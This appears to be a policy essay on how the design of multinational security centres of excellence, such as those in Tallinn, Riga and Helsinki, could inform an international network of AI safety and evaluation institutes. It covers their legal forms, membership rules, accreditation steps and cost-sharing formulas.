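# What multinational security centres of excellence can teach the designers of international AI safety institutes

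## What the security centres and the AI safety institutes are

A centre of excellence, as the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) defined the term in 2003, is a small, usually multinational body that pools experts on one security subject for the states that fund it. Subjects range from cyber defence and naval mines to military medicine and mountain warfare. The centres train people, study past operations, try out new ideas and write guidance, but they do not command troops. NATO accredited the first in 2005 and now recognises 30. A similar centre in Helsinki, outside the NATO scheme, has worked since 2017 on hybrid threats, which are hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage, disinformation and cyber attacks.

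AI safety institutes are much younger. They are government-backed technical bodies that test advanced AI models and study the risks those models pose. Britain's dates from November 2023. A year later, nine states and the European Union (EU) joined theirs into an international network, which so far works mainly through meetings and shared guidance. Governments that wanted a stronger joint body would have to decide who pays for it, whose employees work there, who sets its agenda and what members may keep from one another. The founders of the security centres had to decide the same things, some of them twenty years ago, and their choices have had time to succeed or fail. Both kinds of body are small and technical, and with one exception among the AI institutes, neither kind can issue binding orders.

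### The NATO scheme

NATO's *Centres of Excellence*, the alliance's public overview, traces the centres to a reorganisation that followed a summit in Prague in 2002. The alliance turned one of its commands, Allied Command Atlantic, into Allied Command Transformation, a headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, that handles training, experiments and new concepts rather than operations. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO-Accredited Centres of Excellence 2026 Catalogue* (2026) gives the dates. The idea first appeared in a document on the military command structure dated 14 May 2003. The Military Committee, on which the members' senior officers sit, developed it into a concept on 4 December of that year, and the allies agreed accreditation criteria in 2004.

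The Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC) in Kalkar, Germany, was the first to gain formal accreditation, on 1 June 2005. That is the command's date for the formal act, but a table at the back of the same catalogue gives 1 January 2005. JAPCC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts from 2005 and describes the centre as the alliance's most senior. A centre in Ankara for defence against terrorism followed in August 2006. By the catalogue's dates, 13 centres had accreditation at the end of 2009, and after that the pace dropped to one or two in most years. The newest, a centre in Montreal on climate change and security, gained accreditation in May 2024.

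States take part in a centre in three roles. A framework nation offers the centre, hosts it and largely equips it. Sponsoring nations share the costs, fill posts and vote on the steering committee, which approves the budget and the yearly programme of work. Contributing partners, usually states outside NATO, contribute to the centre and use its products but have no vote. The number of participating states varies widely. The catalogue lists France as the only member of the air operations centre in Lyon and Norway as the only sponsor of the cold weather centre in Elverum, though Britain joined Norway as a contributor in 2025. The cyber defence centre in Tallinn has 39 members. An AI institute that one government ran and opened to others would resemble some of these centres.

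A candidate centre must show expertise in four fields of work, which NATO calls pillars: education, training and exercises; analysis and lessons learned; the development of concepts and experiments; and doctrine, the agreed written principles by which armed forces act. According to Allied Command Transformation, the 30 centres together help to run more than 150 NATO-approved courses and train nearly 20,000 people a year. They have also started over 300 projects on new concepts and, as custodians, draft and revise 42 allied publications. These totals come from the command that coordinates the centres and publishes the catalogue to promote them. They are good evidence that the centres are active, but weak evidence of the effect of their work. That work varies by subject: the centre for civil-military cooperation in The Hague collects observations from the war in Ukraine, while the Norwegian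 centre runs an event at which forces try out autonomous systems in Arctic conditions.

Allied Command Transformation describes the centres as having one foot inside NATO and one outside it.

Accreditation connects a centre to NATO. The procedure has several steps, and the North Atlantic Council, NATO's highest political body, makes the final decision. An accredited centre must follow NATO procedures and standards, must not duplicate what the alliance already has, and must be reassessed periodically. The command carried out eleven of these reassessments in 2025, mostly by visiting the centres. It also expects centres to put NATO's requests ahead of others. The Council may grant a centre international legal status.

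A centre of excellence must come at no cost to NATO, apart from exceptional cases of common funding, and NATO cannot give it orders. A NATO headquarters that wants a study or a course enters a request, the centre judges whether it has the people for the job, and the steering committee accepts or refuses. In return, the centre can deal with universities, companies and non-NATO governments more easily than a headquarters could, and it can publish without committing the alliance to its views. The strategic communications centre in Riga, for example, states that it does not speak for NATO. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *What Is a NATO Centre of Excellence?* (2025) presents the arrangement as a way to gain expertise without enlarging the command structure. That seems true, but it also seems true that NATO has no power to direct these experts and depends on the states that pay them to keep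 doing so.

### Tallinn, Riga and Helsinki

Three centres are the most relevant to AI because their subjects, like AI, span civilian and military life and change faster than official rules do.

Estonia proposed the first of them, the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, in 2004, soon after joining NATO. Allied Command Transformation approved the concept in 2006. Politically motivated cyber attacks struck Estonia in 2007, and the centre's own history, *Our mission & vision*, credits them with alerting the other allies to the threat. Estonia founded the centre with Germany, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Spain on 14 May 2008. NATO accredited it on 28 October of the same year and gave it the status of an international military organisation. At the founding, NATO announced a planned staff of 30, half of them specialists from the sponsoring countries.

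The membership has since grown more than fivefold. Allied Command Transformation's tables from December 2025, before the American departures of 2026, list all 32 NATO allies, though Albania and North Macedonia were still completing their entry to the centre. The tables also list seven states from outside the alliance: Australia, Austria, Ireland, Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and Ukraine. The centre's largest undertaking is Locked Shields, a yearly exercise in which national teams defend simulated networks against a live attack. In 2025 it drew about 4,000 participants from more than 40 nations. The centre also taught nearly 600 people in person that year and about 8,000 online. Outside military circles, it is best known for the Tallinn Manual, a study by independent lawyers of how existing international law applies to cyber operations, first published in 2013 and much enlarged in 2017.

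The Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga works on how governments and armed forces communicate, and on how hostile states manipulate public debate. According to NATO StratCom COE, the centre began work in January 2014 and was accredited eight months later, on 1 September. Latvia, Estonia, Germany, Italy, Lithuania, Poland and the United Kingdom had signed its memorandums of understanding (written arrangements between governments, usually short of a treaty) on 1 July. Finland joined in 2016 and Sweden in 2017, years before either country entered NATO, so being partly outside the alliance helped the centre include non-members.

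NATO StratCom COE's *About us* lists 16 members. Several more states are at various stages of joining, including Belgium, France, Greece and Norway. The Brussels Times' *Belgium joins NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga* reported that Belgium's defence minister, Theo Francken, said the country was joining because it needed expert help in telling fact from manipulation. Much of the centre's output is public research. Its latest survey of online manipulation covered ten platforms, up from two, and found signs of coordination in 7.9% of the interactions it examined. Coordinated bursts of pro-Kremlin posts were about twice as common as pro-Western ones.

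The European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats (Hybrid CoE) in Helsinki is not one of the 30 NATO-accredited centres, despite its similar name. A Finnish law, in force since 1 July 2017, gives it legal personality and the capacity to do its work in Finland. Participation is open to all 36 states that belong to the EU or NATO, and 35 of them participate. The exception is the United States, which left in 2026. Ukraine has an enhanced partnership with Hybrid CoE.

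Hybrid CoE's design largely reflects its role of serving both the EU and NATO, whose memberships differ. The EU includes states outside NATO, such as Austria and Ireland, and Britain, Norway and Türkiye belong to NATO but not the EU. A NATO label would have associated the centre with only one of the two organisations. The participating states govern it through a Steering Board, which approves the work programme, the budget and new members. EU and NATO staff attend by invitation. Hybrid CoE presents itself as the only body through which the EU and NATO can work and exercise together on hybrid threats.

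Its work is also more civilian than that of the other two centres. A permanent Secretariat runs three networks of officials, which cover hostile influence, vulnerabilities and resilience, and strategy and defence. It also has a research team and a team that stages exercises. The networks have over 3,000 members, both practitioners and academics. The core budget is €5 million a year, about half of it from Finland. This centre is probably the most relevant of the three to AI institutes, since AI policy also involves interior ministries, regulators and universities at least as much as armed forces.

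### What an AI safety institute does

Most of an institute's work is testing. Britain's institute, UK AISI, designs and runs evaluations, which are structured tests meant to measure what a model can do, especially where its abilities could cause harm. An early account of its work reports that it tested four large language models from major companies, ran several pre-release tests, published a software framework that others can use for evaluations, and signed a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart, under which the two began joint testing.

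In the simplest kind of evaluation, testers ask a model hundreds of questions and a program scores the replies. Multiple-choice questions are easy to score but reveal less than open-ended ones. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, who worked on open-ended evaluations at the British institute, say the hard part is writing questions with many valid answers and then grading the answers automatically without losing information. Small choices like these can change the result, so two institutes that test the same model with different settings or scoring rules may reach different verdicts without either making a mistake. This is the plainest technical reason for institutes to cooperate.

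The names of these bodies are now a poor guide to what they are. The British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, describe its subject as the scientific study of methods for assessing AI systems. Singapore and Canada have kept "safety" in their institutes' names. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry ministry, ISED, lists France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, and a Safety Unit inside the European Commission's AI Office, which represents the EU.

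The EU's AI Office also has powers that the other institutes lack. It enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models and can demand information from them, and the Commission can fine them. The other institutes test, research and advise. Britain's institute needs a company's consent to test a model before release, because no statute obliges companies to submit their models. In their network's founding document, the members call themselves technical organisations, and the document gives none of them authority over developers.

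NATO's centres have no authority over anyone either, but they differ from AI institutes in who owns what they study. A naval mine centre studies equipment and tactics that belong to the navies that pay for it, while an AI institute studies a private company's product. Except where a law like the EU's applies, the company decides how much of that product the testers see. The centres' experience therefore offers a good deal on how governments can work together, but very little on how to deal with a supplier that would rather not cooperate.

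### The Network and its change of name

The institutes' cooperation began with a statement of intent at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where governments announced that they would work together on the science of AI safety. On 21 November 2024, ten members met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

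The founding text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), is barely more than a page long. It covers "government mandated offices" as well as institutes, which left room for members whose office went by another name. The members set themselves four areas of work: research, common practice in testing, shared ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Each is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The text contains no budget, no voting rule and no procedure for admitting or losing a member. Such a text would not be enough for a security centre to gain NATO accreditation, because its founders must first agree memorandums with one another and with Allied Command Transformation.

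Just before the San Francisco meeting, outside advisers Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) proposed in the commentary *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that the Network take up only work that was urgent, suited the institutes' skills and benefited from being done jointly. Their leading example was agreement on safety-relevant practices, particularly the safety frameworks in which companies set out how they will manage severe risks.

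The Network took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator at the same time. Members confirmed the new name in the first week of that month, when they met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The British institute announced the new name on 8 December, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), and the government's website carried the announcement a day later.

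The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects the group's evolving priorities and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. This explains the words that were added but not why "safety" was removed. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names earlier in the year, which makes it hard to read the Network's choice as purely technical, though no member gives a political reason in the announcement.

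The narrower brief produced results. In February 2026 the members published a list of agreed practices for automated evaluation, along with the questions they had not settled. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the list in the United States, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* linked it to the San Diego meeting. In July 2026 the members of the Network (abbreviated NAAIMES) met again in Seoul, alongside another research conference, and completed their first formal guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the contents: how to define an evaluation's purpose and choose tests to match, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability,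 run the tests and keep records. The guidance is intended for independent evaluators as well as governments. The members plan to cover AI agents next, meaning systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

Twenty months after its launch, the Network had the same ten members and one finished guidance document. That is a modest output, but the security centres also produce documents of this kind. Seven of the nine states in the Network, all except Kenya and Singapore, were members of the Tallinn centre at the end of 2025. Those seven have accepted a steering committee, shared costs and a permanent staff for cyber defence, but have so far chosen a much lighter arrangement for AI.

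| | Legal basis | Members | Budget | Staff | Secretariat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence centre, Tallinn | Memorandum of understanding; NATO accreditation in 2008 | 39 | Paid by members | 30 planned at founding; supplied by members | The centre's own staff, under a director |
| Strategic communications centre, Riga | Memorandums of understanding; NATO accreditation in 2014 | 16, with others joining | Paid by members | Supplied by members | The centre's own staff, under a director |
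| Hybrid threats centre, Helsinki | Finnish law, in force since July 2017 | 35 | €5 million core budget, about half from Finland | Secretariat staff, some on loan from participating states | Permanent, in Helsinki |
| The Network | Mission statement of November 2024 | 10 (nine states and the EU) | None in the mission statement | Employees of the member institutes | None of its own; Britain coordinates |

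## Choosing the legal form and the classes of member

Governments founded each of the three security centres with a memorandum of understanding rather than a dedicated treaty. Tallinn and Riga get their legal standing from NATO's older treaties, and Helsinki from a Finnish statute. The Network has a mission statement but no such legal backing. A founder who wants to copy one of the centres has to consider the law behind its memorandum as well, because most of that law has no equivalent yet for AI.

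### From a state's offer to NATO's approval

NATO cannot found a centre of excellence by itself, because only a member state can offer one. Under the policy that NATO Allied Command Transformation describes, the state makes its offer to the Chairman of the Military Committee, either in response to a list of subjects the Committee has endorsed or on its own initiative. The Committee consults NATO's two strategic commanders and, if it accepts, hands the project to Allied Command Transformation. Older offers went straight to that command. Latvia's chief of defence wrote to the command's head on 20 February 2013 to offer the strategic communications centre, and received a reply on 26 April. The command's website still gives the older route.

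States have several reasons to volunteer. Roberts (2014), in *NATO'S Centers of Excellence*, a paper for a workshop in Vienna, mentions a specialism of its own for a new member, a foothold in a shrinking NATO command structure, a way for smaller countries to share the common burden, and the prestige of a NATO flag on national soil.

The state that makes the offer becomes the framework nation. It writes a concept describing the centre's subject, location, structure and use to the alliance, and then looks for sponsors. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *COE Catalogue 2019* (2019) calls this search the biggest challenge of the process. At a first conference, the framework nation tries to "sell" the centre to other allies. At a second, interested states bid for posts and go through the legal terms. A state in search of sponsors may promise to support another ally's centre in return. Roberts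 says a host must win over at least five allies, but NATO has accepted fewer. Italy's centre for security force assistance gained accreditation in 2018 with only two other sponsors, Albania and Slovenia.

The states then negotiate two memorandums. The operational memorandum is among the states themselves and covers the steering committee, posts, money, security and the host's duties. The functional memorandum is between those states and Allied Command Transformation, and settles how NATO's requests reach the centre. The command supplies templates for both. No minister signed the Riga text. Likumi.lv's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the version on Latvia's official law website, carries the names of six colonels and one lieutenant colonel, most of them their countries' representatives to the command in Norfolk.

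An internal directive of the command prescribes nine formal steps for all this. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO-Accredited Centres of Excellence 2021 Catalogue* (2021) dates one version of it to 24 January 2020, and the public summaries give the number of steps without listing them. The 2019 catalogue, a year older than that version, describes four steps of establishment and five of accreditation. These also make nine, and they are probably the same steps or close to them:

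1. Staff from Allied Command Transformation visit the interested state, answer its questions and help it with the concept.
2. The state makes its formal offer.
3. It campaigns among the allies for sponsors.
4. The states draft, negotiate and sign the memorandums.
5. The new centre fills in a questionnaire on its readiness.
6. A team from the command visits the centre to check the answers.
7. The command sends a report and recommendation to the Military Committee and the North Atlantic Council.
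8. The framework nation formally requests accreditation and, if it wants international status for the centre, requests that too.
9. The Military Committee approves the recommendation, and then the Council does.

The 2019 catalogue puts the time for the whole sequence at between 11 months and two years.

On the visit, the team works from two sets of criteria. Roberts lists seven mandatory ones. A centre must support NATO's transformation, offer something no other NATO body offers, keep credible experts, teach to NATO's standards, protect people and classified material, give allies assured access to its services, and stay in contact with the NATO commands. Four more criteria, such as compatible computer systems, are "highly desirable", and a centre can fall short on them without losing its status. In 2014, and still in the 2021 catalogue, a candidate needed expertise in at least three of NATO's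 four fields of work, but the *NATO Accredited Centres of Excellence 2024 Catalogue* (NATO Allied Command Transformation, 2024) requires all four. An AI scheme with the same rule would exclude a laboratory that only tests models, even if it tested them well.

The branch of the command that helps a state write its concept and supplies the templates also sends the inspectors later. Roberts reported in 2014 that every established centre had passed its initial accreditation, which is hardly surprising given this help. An outsider can infer from a pass that the paperwork, security arrangements and link to NATO are in order, but not much about the quality of the centre's thinking.

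The steps do not always come in the prescribed order. The states behind the space centre in Toulouse signed their operational memorandum on 18 January 2023. The centre passed its accreditation visit that April and, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation, was accredited in July 2023. The functional memorandum, which defines the centre's working relationship with NATO, is supposed to come before accreditation. It was signed only on 13 June 2025, and the centre described that signature as the last step of the process (NATO Space COE, 2025). The centre therefore had NATO's approval for nearly two years without this memorandum. This may reassure founders of an AI body, since the states evidently did not need every document in place before work could start.

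### Where the legal standing comes from

An accredited centre becomes an international body only when the North Atlantic Council activates it under the Paris Protocol of 1952, a treaty on the status of NATO's international military headquarters. Article 14 lets the Council extend that status to other international military organisations. According to Roberts, activation gives a centre legal personality, so it can make contracts in its own name. For the Riga centre, Latvia undertook to request activation on behalf of the other members, and then to seek a supplementary agreement with Allied Command Transformation on the position of the staff.

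Because the protocol was written for soldiers, the Riga memorandum requires every member of staff to be an employee of the armed forces, a defence ministry or an equivalent national body, although it allows civilians in any post. Few AI institutes could currently meet that condition. The American one, for example, is part of a standards agency.

Helsinki's founders had no such treaty to draw on, because their centre was to serve the EU as well as NATO. Hybrid CoE's *Memorandum of Understanding* therefore leaves legal personality to the host. The centre "is intended to" have the capacity it needs within Finland, and Finnish legislation is "expected" to provide it, which it did. The memorandum contains hardly any binding verbs. Its closing section disclaims any rights or obligations under international law or the laws of any participant, and excludes registration with the United Nations, which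 is how states record their treaties.

The Riga memorandum is about as informal as the Helsinki one. It has its own disclaimer, which says that the members do not intend to create rights or obligations under international law beyond those they already have under the North Atlantic Treaty, the agreement on the status of their forces and the Paris Protocol. Both texts also keep disputes out of court and leave them to consultation among the members. The centres differ mainly in the binding law behind their memorandums. Riga relies on treaties that were six decades old when it opened, while Helsinki relies on a Finnish statute, which the other participants have to trust Finland to keep.

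The Network has neither a legal form nor classes of member. Because it is not a legal person, it cannot employ anyone, hold money or sign a testing agreement with a company. A member has to do each of these things in its own name and under its own law. This hardly matters when members exchange views on test methods, but it would matter a great deal if they wanted a joint laboratory, because somebody would have to own the computers, sign for the model and take responsibility for a leak.

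### How long founding took

| Body | Start | Founding document | Time between them | Further legal step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | Estonia's proposal, 2004 | Memorandum, 14 May 2008 | About four years | NATO accreditation, October 2008 |
| Riga | Latvia's offer, 20 February 2013 | Memorandum, 1 July 2014 | 16 months | NATO accreditation, September 2014 |
| Helsinki | The EU's invitation, 6 April 2016 | Memorandum, 11 April 2017 | 12 months | Finnish law in force, July 2017 |
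| The Network | Statement of intent, 21 May 2024 | Mission statement, 21 November 2024 | 6 months | None |

The comparison is rough because each row starts from a different kind of event, but the lighter forms were quicker. The Helsinki centre needed no inspection or accreditation, and it had political backing from both the EU and NATO, which helps explain its speed. Hybrid CoE's *Establishment* recounts that in December 2016 the Council of the EU and the North Atlantic Council both endorsed proposals that supported the plan.

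The founders also wrote the memorandum so that it could take effect before every eligible state had signed. It named 16 states that could sign and required only five signatures, including Finland's. Nine states signed on the first day: Finland, Sweden, Britain, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, France, Germany and the United States. The other seven had all joined by the end of 2018. The founders of almost any kind of body, including one for AI, could use the same rule and lose nothing by it.

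Riga avoided the delay differently, by opening with Latvia as host half a year before it had a memorandum. Tallinn's four-year delay is harder to attribute to procedure, because the concept was approved halfway through and states signed only after the cyber attacks of 2007. States' willingness to take part probably explains more of the difference than the paperwork does.

### Who may join, and what each member gets

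A sponsoring nation in a NATO centre gets a vote. The Riga memorandum also gives it at least one post and free access to the services in the yearly programme. The framework nation is a sponsor with extra duties, and it supplies the steering committee's chair, who has no vote.

The sponsors decide case by case what each contributing partner may see, taking security into account. According to Roberts, a partner contributes under a separate written arrangement, which Allied Command Transformation reviews. Riga also has a class of "other partners", who use its services without contributing, and the steering committee sets the price for both kinds of partner. Riga's definition of a partner covers any organisation or entity, not only states. A non-voting officer from Allied Command Transformation attends steering committees to explain what NATO needs. In 2018 the command asked the centres to find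 out whether their members would also admit an observer from the EU.

Activities are open to all allies, including those that sponsor nothing. Assured access is one of the accreditation criteria, and work that NATO requests through the command is normally free. Sponsors therefore pay for posts, which train their own people, and for a say in what the centre does next, rather than for exclusive use of the results. An AI body that published most of its methods would be in the same position, and its founders would need to be able to explain to a finance ministry why it should pay for something it could read for free.

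Helsinki has a single class of participant, with equal rights. EU and NATO staff attend the Steering Board, but the two organisations are not participants and have no vote. The Board invites an eligible state by simple majority, and the state becomes a participant on the day the Secretariat receives its notification. In a NATO centre, by contrast, a new sponsor and every existing sponsor must sign a note of joining, which for Tallinn today means around thirty signatures. Tallinn has still grown under this rule, but Helsinki's lighter procedure probably helped it grow from nine states to 36 in seven years.

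An AI body would have to choose its own eligibility rule, however, because the Helsinki rule admits only members of the EU or NATO. Five of the Network's nine states (Australia, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea) belong to neither. The Tallinn centre has admitted Japan, South Korea and Australia despite this.

The partner class suits AI institutes less well. NATO encourages its centres to work with industry, and companies supply a centre on mountain warfare or military medicine with equipment and advice. An AI institute, however, tests the companies' products, so a developer with partner status would help to shape the tests of its own models. The institutes need developers' cooperation, but they can get it through contracts for access to particular models, without giving developers a place in the institution.

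### The rule against duplication

A proposed centre must not duplicate the work of NATO or the other centres. Allied Command Transformation checks for overlap when it examines the concept, before the host has spent much. The rule avoids wasting scarce specialists and spares NATO's staff from having to choose between rival sources of advice.

In practice the entry test has not kept the centres' subjects fully apart. Lyon has a centre for air operations and Kalkar one for air power. In the 2026 catalogue, the head of the command urges the centres, now grouped in six clusters, to use one another's products to avoid duplication, which suggests that the test has not fully prevented it. The Helsinki centre is outside the scheme and never had to pass the test, and its work on hostile influence overlaps with Riga's on the manipulation of public debate.

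An AI network would do better to apply the rule against duplication to administration and to plan for duplicate tests. Duplicate administration is a waste in any field, and so are three incompatible software frameworks for the same test. But a second measurement of the same model is useful, because small differences in settings and scoring can change the verdict. If only one laboratory had the right to test for some dangerous ability, nobody would catch its mistakes.

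### The forms now proposed for AI

Governments are making these choices now. Germany decided in June 2026 to found an institute, and a Finnish-Norwegian call in September explored what form international work on AI might take. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The proposals for a joint technical body fall into four groups: a stronger Network, one shared centre, a set of accredited specialist centres in different countries, and a new international institution.

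Strengthening the existing Network would be the easiest option, because the members already know one another and each institute would keep its own secrets and agreements with companies. Germany's decision shows a gap in the rules. The European Commission sits in the Network for the EU and France sits there in its own right, but the mission statement has no rule on whether Germany may do the same or whom it should ask. A paragraph modelled on Helsinki's would settle that. A more serious objection is that, even with better rules, the Network would have no money, employees or power to sign contracts. The members could also adopt the rest of Helsinki's design, with a non-binding memorandum, a statute in one willing country and a small secretariat, while the national institutes continued to do the testing. Helsinki's dates suggest that this would take about a year if a host came forward.

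One shared centre would test every model in the same way and give states too small to run their own institute access to one. Roberts argues that multinational centres attract more resources and credibility than national ones, and that states are more willing to use them. That seems plausible, though his evidence is mostly official assessments, which he describes as uniformly positive. But a company that now admits one government's testers would have to admit employees of every member, and it might show the centre less than it shows a single trusted institute. A shared centre also depends on its host. One in the United States would be closest to many of the largest developers, but in 2026 the American government left the Helsinki centre and gave up its role as framework nation of a naval centre in Norfolk, which is closing as a result.

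Accredited specialist centres would follow NATO's pattern, and the argument for distributed expertise is strongest for this option. Expertise tends to develop where people have had to use it. Norway hosts the centre for cold weather operations, Slovenia the one for mountain warfare, and Estonia the one for cyber defence. A state will also more readily give its best people to a centre on its own soil, in a field where it already has a reputation. The study of AI's risks draws on cyber security, biology, psychology and many languages, and one country is unlikely to lead in all of them. When a specialist centre closes, the others can continue their work, as 29 of NATO's centres will after the one in Norfolk closes.

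The objection is that states offer what they have, which may not be what is needed. The 2019 catalogue named six subjects on which NATO wanted a centre: electronic warfare, human security, joint fires, intelligence and surveillance, logistics, and unmanned systems. NATO has since accredited five more centres, none of them on those subjects. Seven years later, the alliance still has no centre devoted to unmanned systems, even though drones are central to the war in Ukraine. An AI scheme could similarly end up with four centres on evaluation methods and none on a risk that no government wants to work on.

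Accreditation also needs a body to grant it. Roberts recommends the NATO procedure to other fields and suggests the International Atomic Energy Agency as the certifying body for nuclear security centres. AI has no such agency, and no member of the Network has the standing to inspect another and refuse it accreditation. Access would be another problem, since half a dozen AI centres would each have to ask the same few companies for the same model.

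Of the four forms, only a new international institution founded by treaty could place binding duties on states and, through their laws, on developers. It could also admit countries that belong to none of the present groups. The security centres offer almost no evidence for or against this form, because none of them began that way. Tallinn and Riga have international status because their founders could use existing treaties. Negotiators for AI would first have to write an equivalent, and many parliaments would have to ratify it, while AI systems would change several times before it came into force. States that signed Helsinki's memorandum on the understanding that it was not binding might also hesitate to sign a binding treaty.

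The Manchester Compact proposes shared principles rather than an organisation, so it does not fit neatly into any of the four. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Somebody would have to carry out the independent checks, and the Network, which Britain already coordinates, is an obvious candidate. But China, India and Brazil are in the G20 and do not belong to the Network. If they signed the compact, the Network would have to decide whether to admit them as full members, give them something like partner status, or ask them to accept the results of tests they had no part in.

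## Sharing the costs

NATO requires that its centres of excellence cost the alliance nothing. According to the help page *Are NATO-accredited COEs eligible for Common Funding?*, a NATO policy numbered MC 0685 makes the sponsoring nations responsible for "infrastructure, operating and maintenance costs". NATO's funding authorities may make an exception and give a centre common funding, which comes from budgets that all the allies pay into, but the founders of a joint AI body could hardly plan a yearly budget around such exceptions.

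One side effect is that NATO's headquarters, which get the work they request free of charge, have no financial reason to ask for less.

### The Riga formula

Section 9 of the Riga memorandum on Likumi.lv contains the formula by which the sponsors divide the bill:

*a state's share = posts assigned to that state ÷ all assigned posts*

An assigned post is one that a state has agreed to fill, whether or not anyone is working in it. A state that leaves a post empty saves the salary but still pays the contribution. A state can also send extra people outside the agreed table of posts without raising its share.

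Of the 20 posts originally in the Annex A table, Latvia had 13 (65%), Germany had two (10%), and Estonia, Italy, Lithuania, Poland and the United Kingdom had one each (5%).

These percentages apply to a fairly short list of costs in Annex D: office administration, events, publications, outside consultants, transport and course fees for work in the yearly programme, and computer systems and laboratory equipment for particular projects. The members share net spending, so they subtract income from course fees and partners before dividing the costs.

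The formula excludes much of the centre's real cost. Each state pays its own people's salaries, allowances, moving costs and health insurance. When an analyst travels for the centre, the shared budget covers the ticket and the analyst's own government covers the hotel and meals. Latvia provides the offices, furniture, initial computer equipment, heating, electricity and repairs for free, and keeps ownership of the property. It also paid all the costs of 2014, the centre's first year.

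For 2015 the members capped contributions at €25,000 per post. The 20 posts could therefore have brought in at most €500,000, including €325,000 from Latvia and €50,000 from Germany. A British or German officer's salary would have been more than €25,000, so most sponsors probably spent more on the people they sent than on their contributions.

Each year the director drafts a budget and a plan for the following five years. The steering committee has to approve the budget by consensus, and in doing so the members confirm that they will pay, normally within 90 days of the director's request, though every contribution remains subject to the home country's budget process. A state that fails for more than a year to provide its staff or its money loses its vote, and after more than two years it counts as having withdrawn. These sanctions are fairly strong for a text that creates no obligations under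 international law.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a centre splits a shared budget of €2 million equally among 40 assigned posts, so each post costs its state €50,000. A state with eight posts pays €400,000, a fifth of the budget. If it fills only five of them, it still pays €400,000, or €80,000 for each person it sends, plus their salaries.

If another state joins with two posts and the budget stays the same, the cost of a post falls to about €47,600, and the state with eight posts saves about €19,000 a year. Existing members therefore have a financial reason to welcome newcomers, as long as newcomers do not add much to costs.

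The state with eight posts might prefer to give up the three it cannot fill. It would then pay for five posts out of 37, or about €270,000, and the other states' cost per post would rise to about €54,000. Under Riga's rules, it could not cut its bill alone because changing the table would require the other members' consent.

### Fees in Helsinki and small payments by partners

Hybrid CoE uses a simpler system. Finland pays half of the €5 million core budget, and participation fees from the 35 states cover the rest. The average fee is about €71,000 a year, or €74,000 if Finland pays no fee on top of its half. The Steering Board approves the fees annually. The centre's public account of its budget does not break the fees down by state, so readers cannot tell from it whether Malta pays as much as Germany. All participants have equal rights, which is consistent with equal fees but also with fees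 scaled to population or income.

Helsinki's fee, unlike Riga's contribution, does not depend on the staff a state provides. States may lend employees to the Secretariat but are not required to, whereas every sponsor in Riga takes on at least one post. This makes Helsinki's system easier for a small country with no specialist to spare.

Partners of the NATO centres can pay very little. By November 2021, Ireland had paid the Tallinn centre a total of €3,680, all for training courses on subjects such as international law and malware analysis, according to the record of the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament. In return, Ireland could use the course catalogue, join cyber exercises and have a representative on the steering committee. Payments of this size make no difference to a centre's budget, so the sponsors must have had other reasons for admitting Ireland. An AI body could offer similar terms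 to countries that have something to contribute but cannot afford a full share.

### What the AI institutes spend

Britain's institute has the largest published budget of any such body in the Network. DSIT (2025), the ministry responsible for it, allocated £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. According to a footnote, the planned sums are enough to maintain current operations. A year later, HM Treasury added £120 million without saying over what period (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If that money is spread evenly over the last three years of the plan, the institute will have £100 million a year in those years.

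The American centre has much less. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its funding at $11.0 million and reports a request for $28.0 million in fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026. A letter from members of the House of Representatives, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), gives the current figure as $10 million. The fiscal year 2027 request would also cut NIST's laboratory funding by about 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so other NIST programmes would in effect pay for the centre's increase.

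Congress has not yet settled funding for the US federal AI security centre. The stopgap law that now funds the government expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved a bill to write the centre into law and authorise funding for it. An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress still has to provide the money each year. Any international body that counted on an American contribution would face the same yearly uncertainty.

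Figures for the other members are older and harder to compare. The Centre for Future Generations' 2024 survey, *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, found no clear figure for Japan or France.

| Institute | Funding | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £60 million a year, plus £120 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30; no period given for the £120 million | DSIT; HM Treasury |
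| United States | $11.0 million; $28.0 million requested | Current funding; fiscal 2027 | Gates and Szakal |
| Canada | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | Centre for Future Generations |
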